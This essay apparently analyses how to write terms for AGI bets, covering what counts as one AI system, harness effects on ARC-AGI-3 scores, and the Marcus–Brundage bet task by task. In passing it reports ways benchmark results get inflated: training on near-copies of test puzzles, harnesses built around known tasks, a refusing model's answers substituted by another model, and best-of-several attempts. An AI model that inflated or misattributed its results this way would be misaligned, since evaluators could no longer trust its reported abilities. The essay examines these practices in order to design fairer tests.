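| Answer a client's question from 200 pages of documents | A correct answer that points to the right passages |
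| Write a program for someone who can't program | The program does what the person wanted when they use it |
| Plan an event for 20 guests by email | A time, place and budget that meet everyone's stated needs |
| Teach a beginner a topic for an hour | The beginner passes a test that they failed beforehand |
| Learn an office's procedures over ten working days | Handling a new request correctly on the last day, from memory or the system's own notes |

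Five of the 50 cases in the document, programming and event tasks should leave out something essential, and the system should succeed only if it notices and asks. This would test for the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. The office task tests lasting memory because that was GPT-5's weakest domain.

The clause requires a system to pass only five of the six tasks, to allow for bad luck. A system exactly as good as the people, with a 90% success rate at everything, would have a 94% chance of passing each task. If its errors were independent, it would pass all six only 70% of the time, but at least five 96% of the time. The limit on entries guards against good luck. A system with an 80% success rate has about a 1% chance of passing five tasks, but if developers could enter 50 such systems, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass.

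The test would be expensive. If two people each spent up to four hours on each of 300 cases, they could need 2,400 hours of paid work, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Bettors with little money at stake could use fewer cases, but luck would then be more likely to decide the result.

All six tasks involve work on a computer. A skeptic who shares LeCun's doubts about machines in the physical world should add physical tasks and require the system to pass at least one of them. Otherwise a system with no body could reach the pass mark on the computer tasks alone.

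## What counts as a single system

The draft clause for 2030 lists tasks that it predicts no "AI system" will do, but it doesn't define a system. Suppose one company's model passes the game, document and programming tasks, and another company's model passes the other three. Someone could truthfully say that AI can do everything on the list, although each model has passed only half of it.

### Some system for each task, or one system for all

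"AI can do everything on the list" can mean either of two things. If P(s, t) stands for "system s passes task t", logicians write them as

∀t ∃s P(s, t): for every task, some system passes it

∃s ∀t P(s, t): some system passes every task

If one system passes every task, both statements are true. But every task can have some system that passes it even though no single system passes them all. The table shows an example, using published scores and a pass mark of 60%. Most of the scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the table uses the score that ARC Prize measured with its standard harness. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions.

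| System | Humanity's Last Exam | ARC-AGI-3 | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% (fail) | 62.7% (pass) | 72.6% (pass) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% (pass) | 30.2% (fail) | 70.2% (pass) |

Every column contains a pass, but neither model passes all three tests. If the pass mark had been 57%, Astra would have passed all three, and both statements would have been true.

People often claim that one system can do a whole set of tasks, but cite evidence that different systems can each do one of them. When Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three parts of Metaculus's easier question, he credited a different model with each part. AGI Society points out the same problem with OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Another model produced the proof, and Astra only formalized and checked it, so the discovery isn't evidence of what Astra can do.

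Several systems can be much more likely to pass a set of tasks between them than a single system is to pass them all. Suppose three systems each have a 70% chance of passing each of six tasks, and all the results are independent. The chance that the systems pass all six tasks between them is (1 − 0.3³)⁶, or 85%. The chance that at least one system passes all six is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)³, or 31%. The gap would be smaller if a system that passed one task were more likely to pass the others.

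Someone could also easily turn the weaker statement into the stronger one by putting all the specialised systems in one box, adding a switch that sends each task to the right one, and calling the box a system. If the list of six tasks is published, the switch needs hardly any intelligence, because it only has to recognise six kinds of request. But the box may contain no system that can do a task its builders didn't know about. A bettor who wants to exclude the box therefore has to define what counts as one system or keep some of the tasks secret.

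### Four readings, from strict to loose

On the strictest reading, a system is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, with no added tools such as web search or a calculator. Testing such a system measures what the network learned in training. Developers can beat the test by training on close imitations of its tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the benchmark's technical paper, describes a method in which a model invents puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the answers and then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, little in the real test is new to the model. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned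 the code.

Requiring fixed weights also rules out one way of learning. The breakthrough technique in the foundation's 2024 competition was test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test. A system using it scored 53.5% on the private puzzles. People's brains also change when they learn, so this condition could exclude a system for learning somewhat as people do. The ban on tools is unfair for most office work, since most accountants use tools to add up figures.

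A looser condition allows one model in a harness that all the competitors share. This is good for comparing models, because any difference in their scores comes from the models or from how well the harness suits them. But whoever writes the harness can put knowledge of the tasks into it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score reflected the work of people who had studied the first environment. A plain harness avoids this problem, but it can exclude a capable model if it lacks something the model normally relies on.

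Customers mostly use an even looser system, a product that may call tools, start sub-agents or pass work to other models. Testing the product shows what a user can get done with it, but a company could have a specialised program, or even a person, do the work under the product's name. OpenAI openly made a substitution of this kind on a benchmark of medical questions. It used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback when Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, and listed the result as Fable 5.1's score. Tools that a system makes for itself should be treated differently. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. Nobody had told Astra it would need these programs, so they seem to be evidence of its ability. ARC Prize adds that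 its human testers had no such facilities, which makes the comparison with people less direct.

A test limited to products on sale can also rule out a capable model. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The version sold to customers refuses such work. If a bet required that version to do this task, the result would depend as much on OpenAI's safety policy as on Astra's skill.

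The loosest reading counts one developer's whole family of models as a single system, with each model adapted to a different task. The company then needs only one specialist model to pass each task on the list, so the test measures the breadth of its research. This reading could also exclude a small company that had combined several firms' models into an agent with better general abilities than any of them, even though who owns the models doesn't affect how general the agent is.

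### What Metaculus means by "unified"

The easier question on Metaculus requires a "unified" system, which can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the video game. The question's author says he wanted to exclude a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the listed tasks, and didn't really mean the requirement as a further test of introspection.

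A builder could write a router, a program that reads each request and forwards it to one of four models: a chatbot, a pronoun solver, a mathematics program and an Atari player. This would not count as a single system, because the Atari player can't talk about its game. But if the builder let the chatbot watch the screen, the chatbot could report that the character was climbing towards the key, and name everything in the room, without influencing the play. This would match Metaculus's examples but go against the author's stated purpose, so in a dispute he and his two experts would have to choose between the two.

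A judge could interrupt the game to test whether the chatbot is only commenting on it. The judge would ask what the system was about to do and why, then tell it to do something else, such as leave the key and go back one room. If the chatbot and the player exchange no information, the chatbot can only guess at the plan, and the new instruction will not affect the game. This would show whether one part of the system can use information from another, which seems closer to what "unified" means than the ability to describe a screen.

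A system shouldn't be disqualified just because it contains a router, since that would judge it by how engineers built it rather than by what it can do. OpenAI described GPT-5 as a unified system when it launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, although it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. Both models could converse, calculate and explain their answers, so the router mostly decided how much reasoning a request needed. Many single networks also contain small routers that send each piece of text through only some of the network's parts, and human brains have specialised regions.

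### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Each environment has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. But it has to retain what it has worked out, and the harnesses differ in how they handle this.

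The dispute began before Astra's release. In ARC Prize's official tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the public environments, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

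François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He would accept general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, if testers report the settings and the cost.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published its results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

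| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest setting than at the highest setting in the standard harness. On the games it solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and were about 3.7 times as fast. Much of Astra's effort in the standard harness probably went into working out the same things again.

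According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. OpenAI used only the 99.9% in its announcement and said in a footnote that its two changes better match real-world use and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also notes that any developer can use the same features, which weakens the contrast. Its better objection is that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's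 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The adapter seems the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they were thinking three moves earlier. ARC Prize could reply that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence, and that a system with broad competence should manage with notes. That is reasonable, but it means the standard harness tests note-taking as well as learning new games. Neither score settles how robust the ability behind the result is. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this the key question and says that nobody knows the answer, though he calls the result impressive.

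Suppose two people had bet in August 2026 on whether "a single AI system" would score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. Both could have claimed the money on the day Astra launched, because the terms didn't specify which test settings were allowed. Astra's best result with the standard harness was 17 points short, while its worst result with settings that its developer offers to all customers passed by almost 17 points. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, which is far too little to explain the difference.

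Terms that allowed any harness would have made the bet even easier. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Terms that referred to the benchmark's own rules could still have led to disputes. The testing policy in ARC Prize's *ARC Prize Verified* limits each run to $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Astra's runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791, so a skeptic who had bet on "a score under ARC Prize's official policy" could have argued that even the 99.9% score didn't count.

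### Adaptation, new versions, human help and repeated runs

Even when everyone agrees on the system, people can adapt it to each task by training it further, writing special instructions or building a tool. A complete ban on such preparation would be hard to apply, since a new employee also gets some instruction. In a programming test called FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it, among other things, not to create excessive test files and to follow each project's conventions. The message resembled one that Astra gets in OpenAI's programming product, and OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the test, but it was still advice on how to do well at one kind of work. Bettors can set a budget for adaptation, in hours, money or words of instruction, as Marcus and Miles Brundage did in their bet. The budget should cover all the tasks together, because a month of engineering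 for each would be enough to build a set of specialist systems.

A model's name often covers several versions. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one it sells to developers. According to TNW, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing results for Llama 4 from an internal version instead of the public one. A later version isn't always better at everything, as Zvi concluded about GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197*. If a developer replaced its model halfway through a long test, the old version might pass three tasks and the new one the other three, so the product would pass a set of tasks that neither version could pass alone.

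Settings cause the same problem. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and Astra's 99.9% came from "high", while "maximum" gave 98.6%. The difference is trivial here, but a system might need different settings for different tasks. Choosing the setting is part of the system's ability if the system does it itself, but if a person chooses after seeing the results, the test has combined the best results of several systems.

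People can also help without doing any of the task. Someone who decides which model should handle each request is acting as the router and supplies some of the generality that the test is meant to detect. But a rule against all human contact would be too strict. OpenAI's safety checks sometimes pause Astra and ask the user to review an action, though for developers the task stops instead. A user who only approves the action gives the system almost no information about how to do the work.

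Counting the best of several attempts makes a system look more reliable than it is. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so with a pass mark of 95%, the number of attempts allowed would decide the bet. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 55.9% to 68.7%. It would have reached 96% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it and its attempts independent, so it must have failed some tasks repeatedly. Repeating the same tasks therefore shows how consistent a model is, but testing how widely its skill extends requires new cases.

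ARC Prize uses the score from a single run, not an average. This prevents anyone from picking the best result, but luck can determine whether a system near the pass mark passes. If the bet on ARC-AGI-3 had used a pass mark of 60% with the standard harness, Astra would have passed at the maximum setting with 62.7% and failed at the next one down with 59.3%.

### A single-system clause for the end of 2030

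Most people who argue about general AI care about what a system can do for whoever uses it. For the prediction about 2030, the best starting point is therefore a product, with limits on what people may add for each task. The second clause could read:

One system must pass all the tasks that count towards the five. A system is one or more models, with their harness and tools, that a developer offers to all its customers under one name. It may call other programs and models, as long as it decides when to call them and no person does any of the work. The developer names the version and settings before the first case, and nobody changes them until the last case is over. The harness, tools and standing instructions stay the same for every task and contain nothing written for this test. The system may write its own tools and notes during the test and keep them. In each case it gets only the instructions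 that the people get. A person may answer yes or no if it asks for permission to act, but otherwise nobody communicates with it except in exchanges that belong to the task. The group also sets one extra task, of a kind that people do on a computer, and keeps it secret until the developer has named the version. The system must pass this task by the same standard as the others. The first complete run decides the result.

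Under these terms, the developer may use memory settings like those behind Astra's 99.9%, as long as every customer can use them too. The developer may also use a router. The secret task is meant to detect a system that is only six specialist models packaged together, because its builders can't prepare a seventh for work they don't know about. A router with a model good enough to do the unknown task would rightly pass.

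The secret task makes the test slightly harder for a good system. Without it, a system with a 90% success rate at everything had a 96% chance of passing at least five of the six tasks. With it, that system has a 90% chance of passing the whole test. For a system with an 80% success rate, the chance falls from about 1% to 0.4%. Having to pass the whole test twice would lower the 90% system's chance to 81%, so only the first run counts. The 50 new cases in each task already test reliability.

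The clause allows developers to train on similar games or documents, and relies on the test cases being new and private. A skeptic who doubts language models themselves, rather than the products built around them, could require every model to run in the same simple harness, with no outside programs or models. The skeptic would then be more likely to win, and should expect the other side to ask for better odds.

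## The Marcus–Brundage bet, task by task

Gary Marcus has been looking for people to bet against him since May 2022, when Elon Musk wrote that he expected general AI by 2029. A day later, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, work as a cook in any kitchen, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win $100,000 if AI managed at least three. Marcus had adapted the list from one he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote for somebody working with Metaculus. He did not add until June 2024 that a single system had to do all three tasks.

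Other people soon put up money too, but Musk did not answer. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that the pool had grown fivefold within days and that Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus told Musk in another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. This offer was much safer for Marcus than the first because, as *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* explains, he and Hankejh could win by naming just one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI couldn't. Musk ignored this offer too. According to *Elon Musk is on a prediction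 rampage* (Marcus, 2026), Musk also ignored a third offer after predicting in August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

### The terms of December 2024

Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out their terms. If AI systems can perform eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these stakes, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least about 91% sure of winning. Each man will donate his own sum whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

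Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from Marcus's two earlier lists but left out physical ones, such as cooking and driving, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics. They also sorted the tasks by who might be expected to do them.

| | Task, in brief | Expected of | Earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film and discuss it | Ordinary adults | 2022 and 2024 |
| 2 | Read new novels and answer questions about them | Ordinary adults | 2022 |
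| 3 | Write brief biographies and obituaries | Ordinary adults | 2024 |
| 4 | Learn almost any new video game | Ordinary adults | 2024 |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs | Experts | 2024 |
| 6 | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Experts | 2022 |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The very best people | 2024 |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best people | 2024 |
| 9 | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The very best people | 2024 |
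| 10 | Turn published proofs into a checkable form | The very best people | 2022 |

The bet doesn't allow "10 completely separate systems" to perform the tasks, though read literally this would allow nine. The bettors accept some tailoring to each task, on the grounds that a person who had never seen a film couldn't write a great screenplay either, but they exclude a system built entirely for one task. A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, can decide how general the successful systems are. The panel has broad discretion and may take months.

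Under the bet's most unusual term, a task counts if a system could do it for a modest sum, "say, 1 million dollars of compute + 10 person-weeks of effort", even if nobody has tried. This avoids the problem with Metaculus's Atari task, which nobody may ever bother to try. But the judges may have to estimate the result of an experiment nobody ran. The terms don't specify who would pay for the experiment. Ten trials at the full price would cost $10 million in compute, 500 times the larger stake.

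Three of the ten tasks are the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel items, so AI has to do at least one of them to reach eight. If it does exactly one, it must also do all seven of the other tasks. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of doing each of those seven by the deadline and a 20% chance of doing each of the three, all independently. It would then have a 37% chance of reaching eight, compared with an 83% chance of reaching seven. One reader of the announcement wanted to join Marcus's side even if the threshold were seven or six.

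Another reader objected that the three prize-level tasks require considerably more than general AI, since very few people can do any of them. That seems right if general AI means competence about as broad as a human's. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that seven would be evidence against it. If Brundage loses because no machine has written a great book, general AI in the ordinary sense may still exist.

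Forecasts on Metaculus depended heavily on the list of tasks and the deadline. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that, before 2030, AI would do at least three of the five tasks Marcus listed in 2022, which was the pass mark he had offered Musk.

### Films, novels, obituaries and games

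Task 1 is to watch a mainstream film that the system hasn't seen, without reading reviews. The system has to follow the twists, know when to laugh, explain the characters' motives and how they change, and give a summary without spoilers or made-up details. But people disagree about films. A reader commenting on the Marcus and Brundage announcement described a long argument over how far a character in *The Sound of Music* sympathises with the Nazis. One of the bettors replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", followed by points on each side. The reader also thought *No Country for Old Men* leaves open whether the killer murders a certain woman, but someone else pointed out that he checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves, presumably for blood. So the judges would first have to agree on which questions have definite answers.

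GPT-5's middling scores for vision and hearing on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues date from 2025 and are a poor guide to later models. A judge could settle the matter on a film's opening day by asking the system and people who have seen the film once the same questions. To test whether the system knows when to laugh, the judge could record an audience and check whether the system identifies the funny moments about as well as a typical viewer does.

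Task 2 is the same for novels, but also requires answers that go beyond the literal text in ways that would be clear to ordinary people. It is easier to test, because a novel of 100,000 words fits into the input of a leading model. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance of a similar achievement before 2030. The main danger is that the model has already been trained on text about the book. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, looks for obscure detective stories and checks that the models can't reproduce any of the text. Newly published books would be safer still. A judge would need perhaps 20 of them, along with questions that most human readers answer in the same way. The judge would also need a figure for "reliably", which the bet doesn't provide. One reader suggested giving the system a new murder mystery and asking who did it, but many people who can follow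 such a novel fail to guess the murderer.

The third task is to write engaging brief biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, meaning invented facts. The bettors later amended this to require that both match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries. The change made the standard clearer but also higher, since few adults write that well. "Obvious" is still vague, because a wrong date of death would surely count, but an invented childhood friend might be obvious only to the family. Professionals make mistakes too, and in 2009 the *Times* corrected seven errors in one appraisal of the broadcaster Walter Cronkite.

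The evidence on task 3 is mostly opinion. In September 2026, Marcus listed things that smart people can usually do but machines still struggle with, and his first example was "not make stuff up". In late November, Mowshowitz, who is far more impressed by AI, called the models remarkably bad at writing. In a fair trial, a journalist and an AI system would work from the same file of sources, fact-checkers would trace every claim, and editors would rate the results without knowing who wrote which. The judges would also have to decide whether the system may phone relatives, as obituary writers do.

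The evidence is better for Task 4. Given nearly any unfamiliar video game, the system has to pick up the basics in minutes or hours and then solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games when its harness kept its reasoning between moves, though these are small grid games that do not advance until the player moves. Astra also finished Portal for $571, far below the bet's cost limit, but it took 24 hours, and people have been publishing guides to Portal since 2007. Other agents have lost at a harder level of Slay the Spire, but those losses need not count against AI here, because the task requires mastering only the basics, not winning. No system has yet been shown to learn a varied sample of new commercial games, including fast ones, and then solve levels designed by the judges.

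### Legal briefs and bug-free programs

Task 5 is to write "cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". The last condition rules out what happened in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A brief could meet that condition and still misdescribe a real case, which can mislead a court just as badly, though such a brief could still fail the task for not being cogent.

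The clause also doesn't specify how many briefs the system must write, and a reader complained that a single clean one could be a fluke. If a system invents 1% of its citations and each brief has 30, 74% of its briefs will be clean, but the chance that 20 in a row are clean is only 0.2%. A program that looks up each case in a legal database could remove most of these errors. If it cut the rate to one in 10,000, the chance of 20 clean briefs in a row would be 94%. Ten person-weeks seems enough time to build such a check, so avoiding invented cases is probably the easier half of the task. To judge the other half, practising lawyers would have to compare the system's briefs with those of competent colleagues, without knowing which were which.

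Task 6 has the strictest wording on the list. The system must "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert, and gluing existing libraries together doesn't count. Hardly any program of that length written by people is free of bugs, so an expert programmer would fail a literal test. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A reader of the bet pointed out that an operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines in one programming language can hold hundreds of times as much logic as in another.

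People do use AI to write programs of this size. Mowshowitz relays Eli Tyre's claim that 70 hours at the screen over two months produced software that would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. The 7,000-hour estimate came from Claude Fable itself and doesn't measure how many bugs the software has.

The best evidence that AI can write long code without errors comes from mathematics. Claude has written millions of lines of code in Lean, and an independent program checked every step. Someone could argue that this technically meets task 6, if a published proof counts as the description. Marcus could reply that the checker had an exact statement of what the code had to prove, whereas a shop owner who wants a booking system can't give one. The judges would do better to give ten non-experts the programs they ask for, let them use the programs for a month, and compare the number of faults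 with the number in programs written by professional teams.

### Books and screenplays

Tasks 7 and 8 are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, and Oscar-calibre screenplays, "with little or no human involvement". The list Marcus published in April 2024 did not include that condition, so the bet made the tasks harder in that respect. In that list, he described these as things that some of the most skilled humans do "at least occasionally", which suggests that a system needn't succeed every time.

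"Calibre" means no prize committee has to be involved, but it leaves open whether the work must be as good as the winners or only the runners-up. Non-fiction raises another difficulty, because many prize-winning books rest on years of interviews and archival research, and if a person does the interviews, human involvement is no longer small.

One reader suggested mixing the machine's work with prize-winning texts that the judges haven't read. The machine would pass if the judges grouped its work with the winners. This design is sensible, but judges who know the field will have read most of the winners, so unpublished manuscripts by authors of similar standing would be better.

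Current opinions on AI prose are far from that standard. Piper told Mowshowitz's readers that getting good prose from the models is very hard. She finds they write better when she asks them to predict the next scene of an existing book than when she asks them to write one, and she rates Astra well above the rest. Dan Hendrycks, however, thinks Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing. Neither was discussing a complete book, and a judge would need to read several, along with a record of every instruction and edit people supplied.

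### Discoveries without much human help

Task 9 requires "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", again with little or no human involvement. The strongest candidates come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

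The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of theorems already proved in Lean, predates Alpöge's proof, so experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in it is exactly Mathlib's version, not an easier problem under the same name. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A physics student claims to have refuted the proof, but Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026)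 reports that, in the experts' view, everything has held up.

A judge can therefore accept that the result is true, but how much of it Claude did alone is harder to establish. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises Alpöge's four-page account. He started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

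Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that current AI could not have reached it alone. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August 2026, gives him some support. Its staff had asked Claude to try to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude failed, though it found a new result about the zeros. A stronger model might since have managed without Alpöge, but nobody has shown this. Alpöge reports that he chose the approach and supplied one of its main ideas, which is more than "little" involvement on any normal reading.

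OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, may be a better case for Brundage. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the fluid's speed can become infinite in a version of these equations with an outside force. OpenAI says Lean has certified this proof too. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were themselves building on a programme that two other mathematicians had begun. Every discovery uses earlier ideas, so using them can't by itself disqualify a machine. To apply the clause, a judge would want the full record of what people told the agents, and especially of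 who chose the method.

Another question is what sort of discovery counts. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but few people would say that proving the Riemann hypothesis is less important than a typical Nobel-winning discovery. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the announcement "of historic significance". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he has not decided whether to award the prize, and that he said its rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so any award would come after the bet ends.

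"Paradigm-shifting" is more doubtful, because a proof changes a field mainly through the ideas other people take from it. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. Andrew Granville of Montreal called Alpöge's note messy and wanted a better explanation before release, as Omni's *AI-chefen* reports. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, saying that the result does not advance understanding the way earlier work on the problem did. The statement predates the certification, so its doubt about the proof's correctness is out of date, but its point about understanding still applies. Héctor Pasten told Scientific American that a proof people understood would be "something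 like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

That understanding may come soon. Marcus complained that the proof runs to 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge later apologised for joking about. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and a mathematician at Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods. If other mathematicians are using those methods by the end of 2027, it will be hard to deny that the discovery was of the kind the bet requires. Brundage would still have to satisfy the clause on human involvement.

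Before November, hardly anyone expected the result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. This is a good reason not to rule out task 9 in the remaining year.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The original task 10 was to convert arbitrary proofs written for human readers into a form that a computer can check. The bettors softened the task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis. The judges will now test a system on 20 papers from different areas, and it must succeed on all of them. The papers may use only theorems and definitions that existing formal libraries contain, or that the system can add by reading a limited number of extra pages. The bettors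 marked the page limit "TBA".

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a much larger job of the same kind. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. Dozens of Claude agents produced one in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher about what to do next. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate human effort to formalise the theorem, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and "a big step towards automatic formalization of the modern mathematical literature".

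The job probably falls within the bet's budget. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, so the output alone would cost less than $1 million at any price below $167 per million tokens. The cost of the text they read and the computers that ran Lean would be extra. The agents also needed a suitable harness. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project, and they succeeded only on a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which. On the same platform, three ordinary Claude subscriptions were enough to formalise another well-known theorem in three days.

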